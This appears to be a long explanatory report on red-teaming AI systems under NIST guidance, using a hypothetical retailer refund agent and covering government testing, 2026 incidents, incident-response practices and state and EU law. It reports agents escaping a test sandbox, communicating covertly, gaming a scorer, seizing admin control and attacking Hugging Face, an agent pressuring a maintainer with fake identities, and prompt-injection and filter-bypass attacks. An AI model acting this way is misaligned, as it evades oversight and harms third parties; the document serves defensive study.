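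In an appendix to the framework, NIST adds that the people who verify and validate a system should ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it. At the retailer, one group would hold the 500 conversations and another would decide whether the results show that the agent is fit to issue refunds. Because the second group didn't write the test plan, it would have less reason to defend it. A startup with four engineers could hardly manage this separation.

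NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests policies for independent evaluations whose type and robustness are proportional to the risks the organization has identified (GV-3.2-001). A chatbot that recommends gifts might need only a review by a skeptical colleague, while an agent that can spend money probably justifies hiring an outside firm. As with the refund threshold, the organization itself judges how much independence its risks require.

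MEASURE 1.3 mainly concerns whether the testers built the system. It doesn't specify who pays them, who chooses what they examine or who controls their report, and any of these can affect the result.

### Employees, contractors, governments and the public

| Testers | Access | Incentives | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Potentially everything, including source code and past incidents | Their employer pays them and may want to launch on time | What the employer approves |
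| Contractor | What the contract grants, often for a few weeks | The client pays them and may hire them again | What the contract allows |
| Government testers | What the developer agrees to provide, sometimes including unreleased models | No sales depend on the result, but future access may depend on the developer's goodwill | What their agreement with the developer and secrecy rules allow |
| The public | Usually the finished product, as a customer sees it | Prizes, reputation or curiosity | Their own findings, unless the program's rules forbid it |

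A company's own assessment benefits from its access to relevant material, according to NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024). (NTIA, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, is part of the Commerce Department, like NIST.) An engineer at the retailer might mention early on that the agent reads delivery notes, which an outsider might never discover. But that engineer may also have approved the agent's design. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) suggests that outside evaluators could examine the internal assessments, and that independent audits and red teaming may be necessary for the riskiest systems.

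Outside testers may also question a design that did well in their tests. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found only three partial vulnerabilities. FAR.AI still criticized the product's heavy reliance on monitoring, which could be a single point of failure. A company that asked only for a count of flaws would have missed this criticism.

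Members of the public usually have the least access, but there are many of them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states that public bug bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. The retailer also has a reason of its own to start with specialists, because a bounty would invite strangers to try to defraud it.

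### What government testers found in 2025

In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The work continued after the institute became CAISI, alongside similar work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Both companies describe the arrangements as voluntary.

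In July 2025, CAISI's testers found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. At first they thought the product's other protections would stop an attacker from using either one. They then combined the two flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, which worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could under certain circumstances have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

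A penetration tester looking only for software defects might have dismissed these two defects, and a tester who attacked only the model might have missed them. CAISI found the danger because its team included specialists in both cybersecurity and AI agents. OpenAI doesn't report the number of attempts, so the success rate of about 50% shows that the attack was practical but is weak evidence of how often other attackers would succeed.

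In May 2025, AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers versions of its models without some of the usual protections, prototypes, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI repaired the product in response to some and retrained its filters in response to others.

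An attacker without this access would have had a harder time. Toward the end of the work, getting past all the safeguards took sophisticated techniques. Developing such an attack also set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing it.

At Anthropic, the government teams tested filters that detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They found that text falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the material could defeat an early version of the filters, and Anthropic patched the flaw. After another attack, the company restructured its safeguards, because patching that attack alone would have left similar attacks possible.

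The public learned most of this from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirm the work but refer readers to the two companies' posts for details of the improvements. The posts are detailed and disclose serious flaws, but readers can't tell which findings the companies left out. CAISI has been freer to publish unfavorable results about DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and test without asking the developer.

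### The July 2026 incident

ExploitGym tests whether an AI agent can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet, with some safeguards disabled to show the most its models could do. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report shows that warnings came well before the break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 5, after agents had overloaded a shared software service, responders discovered that agents had also taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service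 offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7.

By the next day, agents had found new ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until July 20, after another alert. It stopped the ExploitGym tests and told Hugging Face, then disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

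OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, to study the agents' behavior with a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The two reports explain the attack differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Both aims may have been present among the 700 agents, but they need different fixes, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

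Faulty test material contributed under either explanation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents also believed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately, and they worked hard to defeat this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

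The decisions in June and July were failures of governance as well as security. The on-call staff received an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI says that when it resumed testing, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the messages between agents. OpenAI has since said it expects responders to an urgent alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. It is also clarifying who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

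Disabling the safeguards made the test more informative and more dangerous. OpenAI later found that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. But a test under those conditions wouldn't have measured the models' full hacking ability. An evaluator who needs that measurement has to rely more on the test environment to contain the agents.

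### How independent was the investigation?

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis. They spent six days at its offices and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They could not read all of this material in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

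OpenAI set the scope, which left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on its own infrastructure, and its investigation process. It could also remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

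This candor makes the report more credible on how the agents behaved. It helps much less in judging OpenAI's management, because the public still depends on the company's own account of why the test continued in June and resumed in July. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work.

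Independent testers can also lose control of a test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

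AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. It admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. A second testing organization reported incidents on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Hiring outside testers can add risks. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, says a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

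### The October 2026 key practices

Many of the voluntary key practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16 read like a response to the summer's incidents. The agencies advise evaluators to give agents access only to what their tasks require, send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and keep agents from communicating outside intended channels. They also advise evaluators to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in these controls frequently.

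They also advise giving each agent instructions that state the scope of its task and any restrictions. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear that earlier models needed that instruction. But a written scope is weak protection on its own. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognized that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. A written scope is probably more useful to the people monitoring the agents, who need to know what counts as a violation.

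Before using these controls, evaluators should have both people and AI systems attack them. This red teaming targets the test environment, including the monitors, rather than the model under evaluation. The agencies would allow AI systems to carry out these attacks only where an action outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems, since the attacking agent might escape too.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that outside auditors and evaluators should assess an organization's controls, monitoring and incident detection methods. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a test starts or resumes. The National Law Review adds that this decision should follow a structured risk assessment, which can cover several runs. Reusing an assessment saves work, but AISI's experience suggests that it should expire when a more capable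 model arrives.

Before restarting after an incident, an organization should check that its shutdown mechanisms and monitors work and that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agents' actions. These checks might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had blocked the routes that agents used in June, but in July the agents found others. The organization therefore also needs to try new attacks to look for other ways out, because a replay only tests the controls against what the agents already did.

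### Why prompt injection is not a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes actions that neither the operator nor an adversary told it to take, and those actions compromise the measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The definition excludes prompt injection and actions by a model that someone has deliberately given a backdoor.

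In a cybersecurity incident, an information system is the target, while in a control incident, the AI system causes the problem. The same event can be both. The July break-in was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face.

The distinction helps in deciding what to fix. If an outsider's e-mail caused the retailer's agent to issue a bad refund, the retailer should look at its filter and the agent's permissions. If the agent did it unprompted, a better filter wouldn't help, and the cause may lie in the agent's training or instructions.

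The line is harder to draw when agents influence one another. OpenAI says that messages from other agents led some of its agents away from their goals. Those messages came from neither the operator nor an attacker in the usual sense. If they count as adversarial instructions, many of the 700 agents' actions could fall outside the definition, although the agents that started the attack would still fall within it. The agencies almost certainly did not intend to exclude the others, so it makes more sense to judge the group's behavior as a whole.

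The TechRadar article calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot and objects that the document is written for AI developers instead of their victims. The exclusion is reasonable in a document about agents that depart from their instructions, but a company that deploys agents can't use the document as a complete incident plan. To fill some of the gap, NIST is considering a two-part update to its general incident guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunction.

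### Governing the test program

The AI RMF's Govern and Map functions apply to a test program as well as to the system it tests. A GOVERN 1.6 inventory that listed only products would have omitted the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Under MAP 1.1, an organization would record its assumptions about the test environment, such as that agents can't communicate with one another, so that someone could try to disprove them. Its MAP 5.1 impact estimate would include companies that have no part in the test. Under GOVERN 2.1, it would name the person who can stop a run outside working hours.

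The retailer's tests are far less dangerous, but its testers plan to use a language model to write and send attacks. They should let the model send messages only to the test copy's address, so that a typing error doesn't send 500 fraudulent messages to another shop. For the few attacks on the live agent, they need a spending limit and someone in the payments team who knows about the test. They should also store successful attacks as carefully as passwords, because a thief could use them until the retailer repairs the agent.

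An automated attacker also needs a stopping point. If the retailer's refund controls work perfectly, a program trying to obtain an improper refund has an impossible task, much like the agents in ExploitGym. The testers should therefore tell it that failure is an acceptable result and have ordinary code stop it when it reaches its attempt limit.

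## From findings to release decisions, repairs and new tests

The retailer's 300 e-mail attacks obtained no refunds, but they came from only ten templates. After correcting for this, the upper limit on their success rate is about 9%, above the 1% threshold. If a tester exploring the system also got a refund by hiding instructions in a delivery note, the retailer would decide what to do about both results under Manage, the last of the framework's four functions.

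### What a usable finding contains

If a tester reports only that "the agent can be tricked into giving refunds", engineers have to rediscover the attack and managers have to guess how much it matters. A fuller record of the delivery-note attack might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Agent release 3.2, with the model version, instructions, tools and filter settings of March 14 |
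| Claim broken | The agent issues refunds only for verified orders |
| Result | A second $180 refund on an order the retailer had already refunded, in 6 of 50 repetitions |
| Steps | Full text of the note and all transcripts, in a restricted folder |
| Severity | High, because any customer can try it and repeat it |
| Owner | Manager of the order-database team |
| Deadline | Before the agent's release |
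| Retest result | None yet |

The owner needs the authority and budget to make the repair, which the tester usually lacks. The finding stays open until a retest result fills the last row, because a finished repair may not work. The restricted folder follows the advice in NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook page for this function, to keep such documents in a secure repository accessible to the people who need them.

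NIST also suggests recording near-misses (MG-4.3-002). If the payment service's cap had rejected the refund, the retailer would have lost nothing, but it would still know that the agent had disobeyed its instructions.

### Ranking findings and choosing a response

Under MANAGE 1.2, an organization ranks its risks by impact, likelihood, and the resources or methods available to treat them. Suppose the testers also found that the agent revealed a fictional customer's address in 1 of 500 conversations, and that very long messages delayed other customers' replies in 9 of 10 attempts. The Playbook suggests giving priority to physical safety, legal liability, regulatory compliance and harm to people, so the address leak should rank well above the delays, even though it occurred far less often. It might even rank above the refunds, since the retailer can absorb a $180 loss but can't undo the disclosure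 of an address. If an engineer can fix the delays in ten minutes, though, the retailer can do that immediately.

MANAGE 1.3 lists four possible responses to a high-priority risk. The retailer could mitigate the delivery-note risk by having its filter scan the notes. It could transfer some of the loss to an insurer. It could avoid the risk by removing the refund tool, so that the agent only answers questions. Or it could accept the risk and pay for the losses. Insurance wouldn't help much with the address leak, because the customer would still suffer the harm.

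In MG-1.3-001, NIST suggests mitigating, transferring or avoiding risks that exceed the organization's tolerance. It does not list acceptance as an option, and this omission becomes important when the retailer decides whether to release the agent.

### Repairs and retests

Suppose the engineers extend the e-mail filter to delivery notes and the testers replay the attack. The attack worked only 12% of the time before the repair, so one failed replay is weak evidence that the repair helped. If the repair had done nothing, 24 replays in a row would still all fail about 5% of the time, so 24 straight failures are fairly good evidence that it had some effect. If the attack had originally worked 2% of the time, the testers would need about 150 straight failures for equally strong evidence.

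Those replays show only that the filter stops this particular note, perhaps because it matches a few of the words. Attackers can adapt, as Nasr and colleagues did, so the retailer's testers should learn how the repair works and get a new budget for defeating it with other wording, other languages and other boxes on the order form, such as the gift message. They should also send ordinary notes, because a filter that blocks "please leave the refund form with my neighbor" would annoy honest customers.

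If the agent doesn't need delivery notes, a better repair might be to stop the lookup tool from returning them. An engineer could confirm that by reading the code.

Repairs can also stop working. In MG-1.3-002, NIST suggests monitoring how robust and effective controls are, with red teaming as one method. It sets no interval, so the retailer has to decide which changes require a new test.

| Change | Why an old result may no longer apply | What to test |
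|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | The new model may respond differently to the same text | All saved attacks, then new ones |
| The retailer trains the model further on its own e-mail | The extra training may weaken the model's safeguards | All saved attacks, then new ones |
| The agent gets a new tool | An attacker has something new to misuse | Attacks on the tool, alone and combined with refunds |
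| The agent reads a new source of data | An attacker may be able to plant instructions there | Indirect prompt injection through that source |
| An incident occurs or someone publishes a new attack | Attackers may know something the testers didn't | That attack and variations on it |

The Profile supports several of these triggers. NIST suggests verifying that further training has not compromised security controls (MS-2.7-008), and reassessing a model's risks after setting it up to retrieve documents (MG-3.1-003). It also suggests reviewing the original reasons for judging a system safe, especially when the system operates in new circumstances (MS-2.5-006). For the retailer, new circumstances would include starting a holiday sale in a country where it has never traded.

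A full exercise after every small change would cost too much. Instead, the retailer can run its saved attacks automatically each time and bring in human testers for the changes listed in the table. The retailer also needs the developer to announce model updates or let it stay on a fixed version. Otherwise, it may not know that a retest is due.

### How many findings get fixed

In MS-2.7-006, NIST suggests measuring the rate at which an organization implements recommendations from security checks and incidents, and how quickly the system improves as a result. The best recent figures come from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. Its customers had resolved 38.4% of the serious findings from tests of AI and language-model systems in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026). This rate had nearly doubled in a year but was still the lowest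 of any system type Cobalt tracks. About one in three AI findings was high-risk, compared with about one in eight for other systems.

Help Net Security gives three reasons for the low rate: few people understand both security and AI, most AI projects are new and have immature security processes, and the repair often depends on the company that supplies the model. The third reason applies to the retailer. If the weakness is in the developer's model, the retailer still needs someone responsible for the finding, who can restrict the agent until the developer fixes the model.

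Muncaster (2026), in *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*, reports that the time to resolve a finding also rose, from 19 to 36 days. Muncaster calls the figure a mean and Help Net Security calls it a median, so it is hard to interpret exactly. The increase may be a good sign if teams have started closing difficult findings that they used to leave open. But the figure covers only resolved findings, so it leaves out the 62% that were still open and might stay open for years.

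These figures describe Cobalt's customers, who chose to pay for testing, and include ordinary software flaws in products that use AI, so they don't measure how often prompt injection flaws are repaired. A company's own repair rate can also mislead. A company that closes 18 of 20 findings can report a 90% repair rate even if the two still open let strangers move money. The retailer should report the rate separately for each level of severity, and count a finding as fixed only after a successful retest.

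### The refund agent's release decision

Under MANAGE 1.1, an organization determines whether a system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST suggests giving test results to the people with authority to approve a release (MS-2.3-003). It also suggests verifying and documenting that the results of structured public feedback, in which NIST includes AI red teaming, were used in decisions about design, "go/no-go" approval, monitoring and retirement (MS-4.2-005). For the refund agent, that means a written decision that cites the test results and explains what the managers did about them.

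Suppose the agent handles honest requests well and the delivery-note repair passes its retest. The e-mail result still misses the threshold. With 2,000 attacks a month and an average refund of $50, a 9% success rate would cost $9,000 a month, nine times what the finance director will accept, though the true rate could also be close to zero. The managers have three main options.

**Human approval.** A clerk could approve every refund before the money moves. If honest customers receive 2,400 refunds a month and each takes two minutes to check, the checks would take 80 hours a month and cost $2,000 at $25 an hour. A clerk who caught 90% of fraudulent refunds would reduce the 9% limit to 0.9%, just inside the threshold.

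However, the retailer would also have to test the clerk. If testers mixed 50 fraudulent refunds into the ordinary work and the clerk caught 45, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 20%, which would put the combined limit near 1.8%. An ordinary program could reject any refund for an order that is unpaid or already refunded, so the clerk would only have to judge whether the request came from the real buyer. The Playbook includes such business rules among its suggested controls.

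**More varied testing** would let the agent pass without any changes if the testers wrote 300 unrelated attacks and none succeeded. But testing doesn't make the agent safer, and a fairly good agent could easily fail. If attacks had a true success rate of 0.5%, half of what the retailer allows, the agent would have a 78% chance of failing a 300-attempt test by giving at least one refund. Even if the test had 500 attempts and allowed one refund, the same agent would fail about 71% of the time.

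**Signed acceptance.** An executive could accept the risk and release the agent immediately. This is the cheapest option at first and the easiest to abuse. The retailer doesn't know whether the risk exceeds its tolerance, so the signed acceptance should state the possible loss of $9,000 a month and expire on a fixed date. An executive who is content to lose that much should change the written tolerance instead of signing an exception to it.

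The daily cap doesn't solve the problem. Honest refunds average $4,000 a day, so the retailer might set the cap at $5,000 to leave room for busy days. Thieves could then take $1,000 on an average day, which is the fraud budget for the whole month.

The retailer should probably release the agent with both the order check and human approval once the two together meet the threshold in a test, and run the more varied attacks in the meantime. It can remove the human approval if the agent later passes without it. If the combined test fails, the agent should answer questions and leave refunds to people. Under MANAGE 2.1, NIST asks organizations to consider viable non-AI alternatives, and the retailer presumably issued refunds before it had an agent.

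An executive still has to sign off on the remaining risk. Under MANAGE 1.4, an organization documents residual risks to end users and to those who acquire the system. The NIST Playbook suggests marking which risks the organization has accepted, transferred or barely mitigated. According to NIST, documenting these risks requires a provider to consider the risks of deployment fully and informs users about possible harm. The retailer can tell customers that an AI system reads their messages and might disclose order details by mistake, without publishing instructions that thieves could use.

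### Monitoring the agent and switching it off

MANAGE 4.1 calls for a plan to monitor the system after release that includes users' reports, appeals, incident response and a way to retire the system. The retailer could check the agent's refunds against its order records every night and have a person read a random sample of conversations. Larger companies may find this harder. According to ExecutiveGov, a government news site, NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring lists fragmented logs and the difficulty of detecting gradual decline among the obstacles.

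Under MANAGE 2.4, an organization assigns responsibility for overriding or deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. NIST suggests that the organization set criteria for deactivation in line with its risk tolerance (MG-2.4-004) and plan how to tell people about workarounds (MG-2.4-001). The retailer might have the engineer on duty withdraw the refund tool after three unauthorized refunds in a day, and send customers to a web form instead.

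In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It recommends a short-term containment plan for every system before deployment. The web form would therefore have to remain usable for weeks, not just an afternoon. The National Law Review reports that, under the October key practices, an organization resumes only when its leaders are satisfied with the risk. The retailer could adopt the same rule.

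MANAGE 2.3 covers previously unidentified risks. An organization can't plan for these in detail, but it can prepare what every response needs, such as contact details for the developer and the payment company.

### From incidents back to tests

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (Internal Report 8621), published on November 2, 2026, covers a May workshop on AI incidents that had more than 400 participants. Many of the gaps it identifies would make it harder for the retailer to turn a real theft into a new test.

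According to ExecutiveGov's account of the workshop, ordinary security monitoring may miss prompt injection. When a thief fools the refund agent, the network logs show an authorized program making a normal request to the payment service. The retailer therefore needs its own record of the message, the order data the agent read, the model version and each use of a tool. MeriTalk reports that participants saw a conflict between keeping such records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. Replacing customers' names with codes and restricting access would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because customers' e-mails can contain other sensitive information.

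A related question is how long to keep the records. The TechRadar article describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police in July 2026. The tip went undetected for 72 days, and a company that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had little left to investigate by then.

Investigators may also struggle to reproduce a failure, so the retailer should repeat the attack many times on the same version, as it would when testing a repair. The retailer may also need evidence that only the developer holds. Workshop participants called for contracts with audit rights, incident notification and commitments to preserve evidence. Isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can reach several services, so the retailer should be able to revoke the agent's credentials for the refund tool directly.

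MeriTalk adds that NIST plans to review its guidance on log management and incident response but has set no deadlines. The retailer can start with the Profile, in which NIST suggests post-mortems to find root causes (MG-4.2-002). If a thief got a refund through a gift message, the retailer should add that route to its records under Map, correct its estimate of how often such thefts occur, and add the attack and several variations to its saved tests. It should also find out why the red team missed the attack. If the testers never had permission to place a gift order, adding the attack to the saved tests would not correct that mistake.

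## When laws and regulators give the tests consequences

A legislature can make testing part of a legal defense, and a court can treat a test report as evidence, though NIST itself can't fine a company for ignoring its framework. Congress has passed no general law requiring companies to red-team their AI systems, so most American law on the subject comes from the states.

The retailer's record of the delivery-note attack could therefore help or hurt the company. If the last row records a successful retest, the record is good evidence of care. If the finding is still open eight months later, the record shows that managers knew about the weakness and didn't fix it.

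### Texas: discovery through red teaming

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, or HB 149 (Texas Legislature, 2025), prohibits a short list of uses of AI, effective January 1, 2026. A company may not, for example, deploy a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the act.

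Under section 552.105(e), a court may not find a company liable if the company discovers the violation in any of these ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or someone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial or red-team testing
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework

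A company that finds a violation by red teaming its own system therefore doesn't need to follow any framework to use this defense. Following the whole Profile doesn't help a company under this provision unless it finds the violation. The statute makes compliance with the Profile only a condition on the internal-review route, although the law firm DLA Piper (2025) presents it as a separate defense.

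The defense also doesn't require a company to repair anything. Read literally, it would cover a company that found a violation in March and was still committing it in December. A judge might well resist that reading, because elsewhere the act gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them. Within that period, the company must document how it cured the violation and make any policy changes needed to prevent another. A record of the finding, the repair and a retest would be useful documentation. A company that doesn't cure the violation faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 if the court considers it curable, $80,000 to $200,000 if not, and up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

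This defense probably protects companies less than it seems to, because the main prohibitions on private companies depend on intent. Suppose testers find that a shop's chatbot encourages distressed customers to hurt themselves. If the shop never intended that, it hasn't broken the act and doesn't need the defense. But if its managers read the transcripts and leave the chatbot running, the attorney general has a better argument that they intended the result. Testing before launch avoids most of this risk, since the attorney general can't seek a penalty over a system the company hasn't deployed.

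The act mostly doesn't cover the refund agent. Tricking a shop out of money isn't a prohibited use, and a company isn't liable when somebody else uses its system in a prohibited way.

### Colorado: a stricter defense that is about to disappear

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) addressed discrimination by AI systems in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. It offered a similar defense on much stricter terms.

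| Condition | Texas, HB 149 | Colorado, 2024 act |
|---|---|---|
| How the company finds the violation | Feedback, testing, state guidelines or internal review | Feedback it encourages, red teaming as NIST defines or uses the term, or internal review |
| Whether it must cure the violation | The defense has no such condition | Yes |
| Whether it must comply with a framework | Only if it relies on internal review | Always |

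To use the defense in Colorado, a company had to prove that it met the conditions for both the testing and the framework. It could comply with both the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, with another recognized framework at least as strict as the act, or with one that the attorney general had designated. A company that red-teamed its hiring software, found discrimination and fixed it within a week would still have had no defense without a qualifying framework.

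Pairing the AI RMF with ISO/IEC 42001 partly made up for the framework's lack of a pass mark, because ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that an auditor can check and certify. But a defendant would still have had to prove compliance with both, and lawyers could have argued at length about what it means to comply with a set of voluntary outcomes.

They are unlikely to get the chance. Colorado planned to start applying the act on February 1, 2026, then postponed it to June 30. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27 while a lawsuit was pending. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14 that takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Judging by the wording of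 the two laws, the 2024 act remains law until the replacement takes effect.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no defense based on red teaming or NIST's framework. It also drops the requirements for a risk management program and impact assessments, as the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences a decision about, for example, their job, loan or housing. After an unfavorable decision, they must let people correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review. The new law almost certainly does not cover refunds.

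Two provisions of Colorado's law still bear on testing. Developers must tell the companies using their systems about known limitations and significant updates, which would help those companies decide when to retest. The state's attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, but not if the company knowingly violated the law. A company could therefore lose its chance to fix the problem before a lawsuit if a report shows that its managers already knew about the violation.

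Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will still use AI governance frameworks to show reasonable care. That may be a good argument, but a company would have to persuade a court to accept it, whereas the 2024 act made compliance with such a framework part of a defined defense.

### Duties to test the largest models

The European Union made testing compulsory for the companies that build the most powerful models. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk," and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations belongs in this category. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests to identify and reduce systemic risks. From August 2, 2026, the act lets the European Commission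 fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their models as well. This isn't required if the model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed, or if they searched and could not find anyone suitable. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it is meeting its duties under the act. The code has thus gained legal weight in much the same way as NIST's Profile has in Texas, except that Europe requires the testing itself.

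California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, relies more on public disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they assess the risks, use outside evaluators and take account of national and international standards. They must also summarize the results of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law lets developers choose their test methods, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including failing to follow the published framework.

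These provisions apply to the developer of a very large model, so neither law requires the retailer to test anything under them. They also concern the model more than the systems other companies build with it. The developer's adversarial testing could satisfy a European regulator even if the retailer's agent would still follow instructions in a delivery note.

### What bank examiners can ask for

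The Treasury Department released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in early 2026, after developing it with regulators and industry groups. According to the department's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, the framework adapts NIST's AI RMF to the financial sector's operations, regulations and consumer protection duties.

The framework contains 230 control objectives, more than three times the number of subcategories in the AI RMF. KPMG describes them as an extension of NIST's functions, categories and subcategories. KPMG also lists two earlier documents among the framework's references: the Generative AI Profile, in which NIST suggests red teaming, and 2011 guidance in which the Federal Reserve asked banks to have independent, informed people challenge their models.

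A firm starts with a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. It then uses a matrix that lists the controls, a guidebook for putting them into practice and a reference guide with further detail. The framework is voluntary, and its controls are scalable, so a small credit union doesn't have to do everything a multinational bank does (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026).

Even so, a bank has a stronger reason than the retailer to follow voluntary guidance, because government examiners regularly inspect banks. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* notes that many of the controls name the system behavior, the responsible owner and the evidence that a firm should be able to show to auditors and supervisors. The law firm adds that state regulators look to such guidance to learn what good practice is. If an examiner asks how a bank knows that its chatbot won't reveal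 account balances, a dated test report with the repairs and retests attached is a much better answer than "we follow the framework."

An examination also usually happens before anyone sues, and the examiner can order improvements without proving that a customer suffered a loss. This gives a bank a reason to look for problems early. A company without a supervisor may not have to show its test results to anyone until something has gone wrong.

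### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

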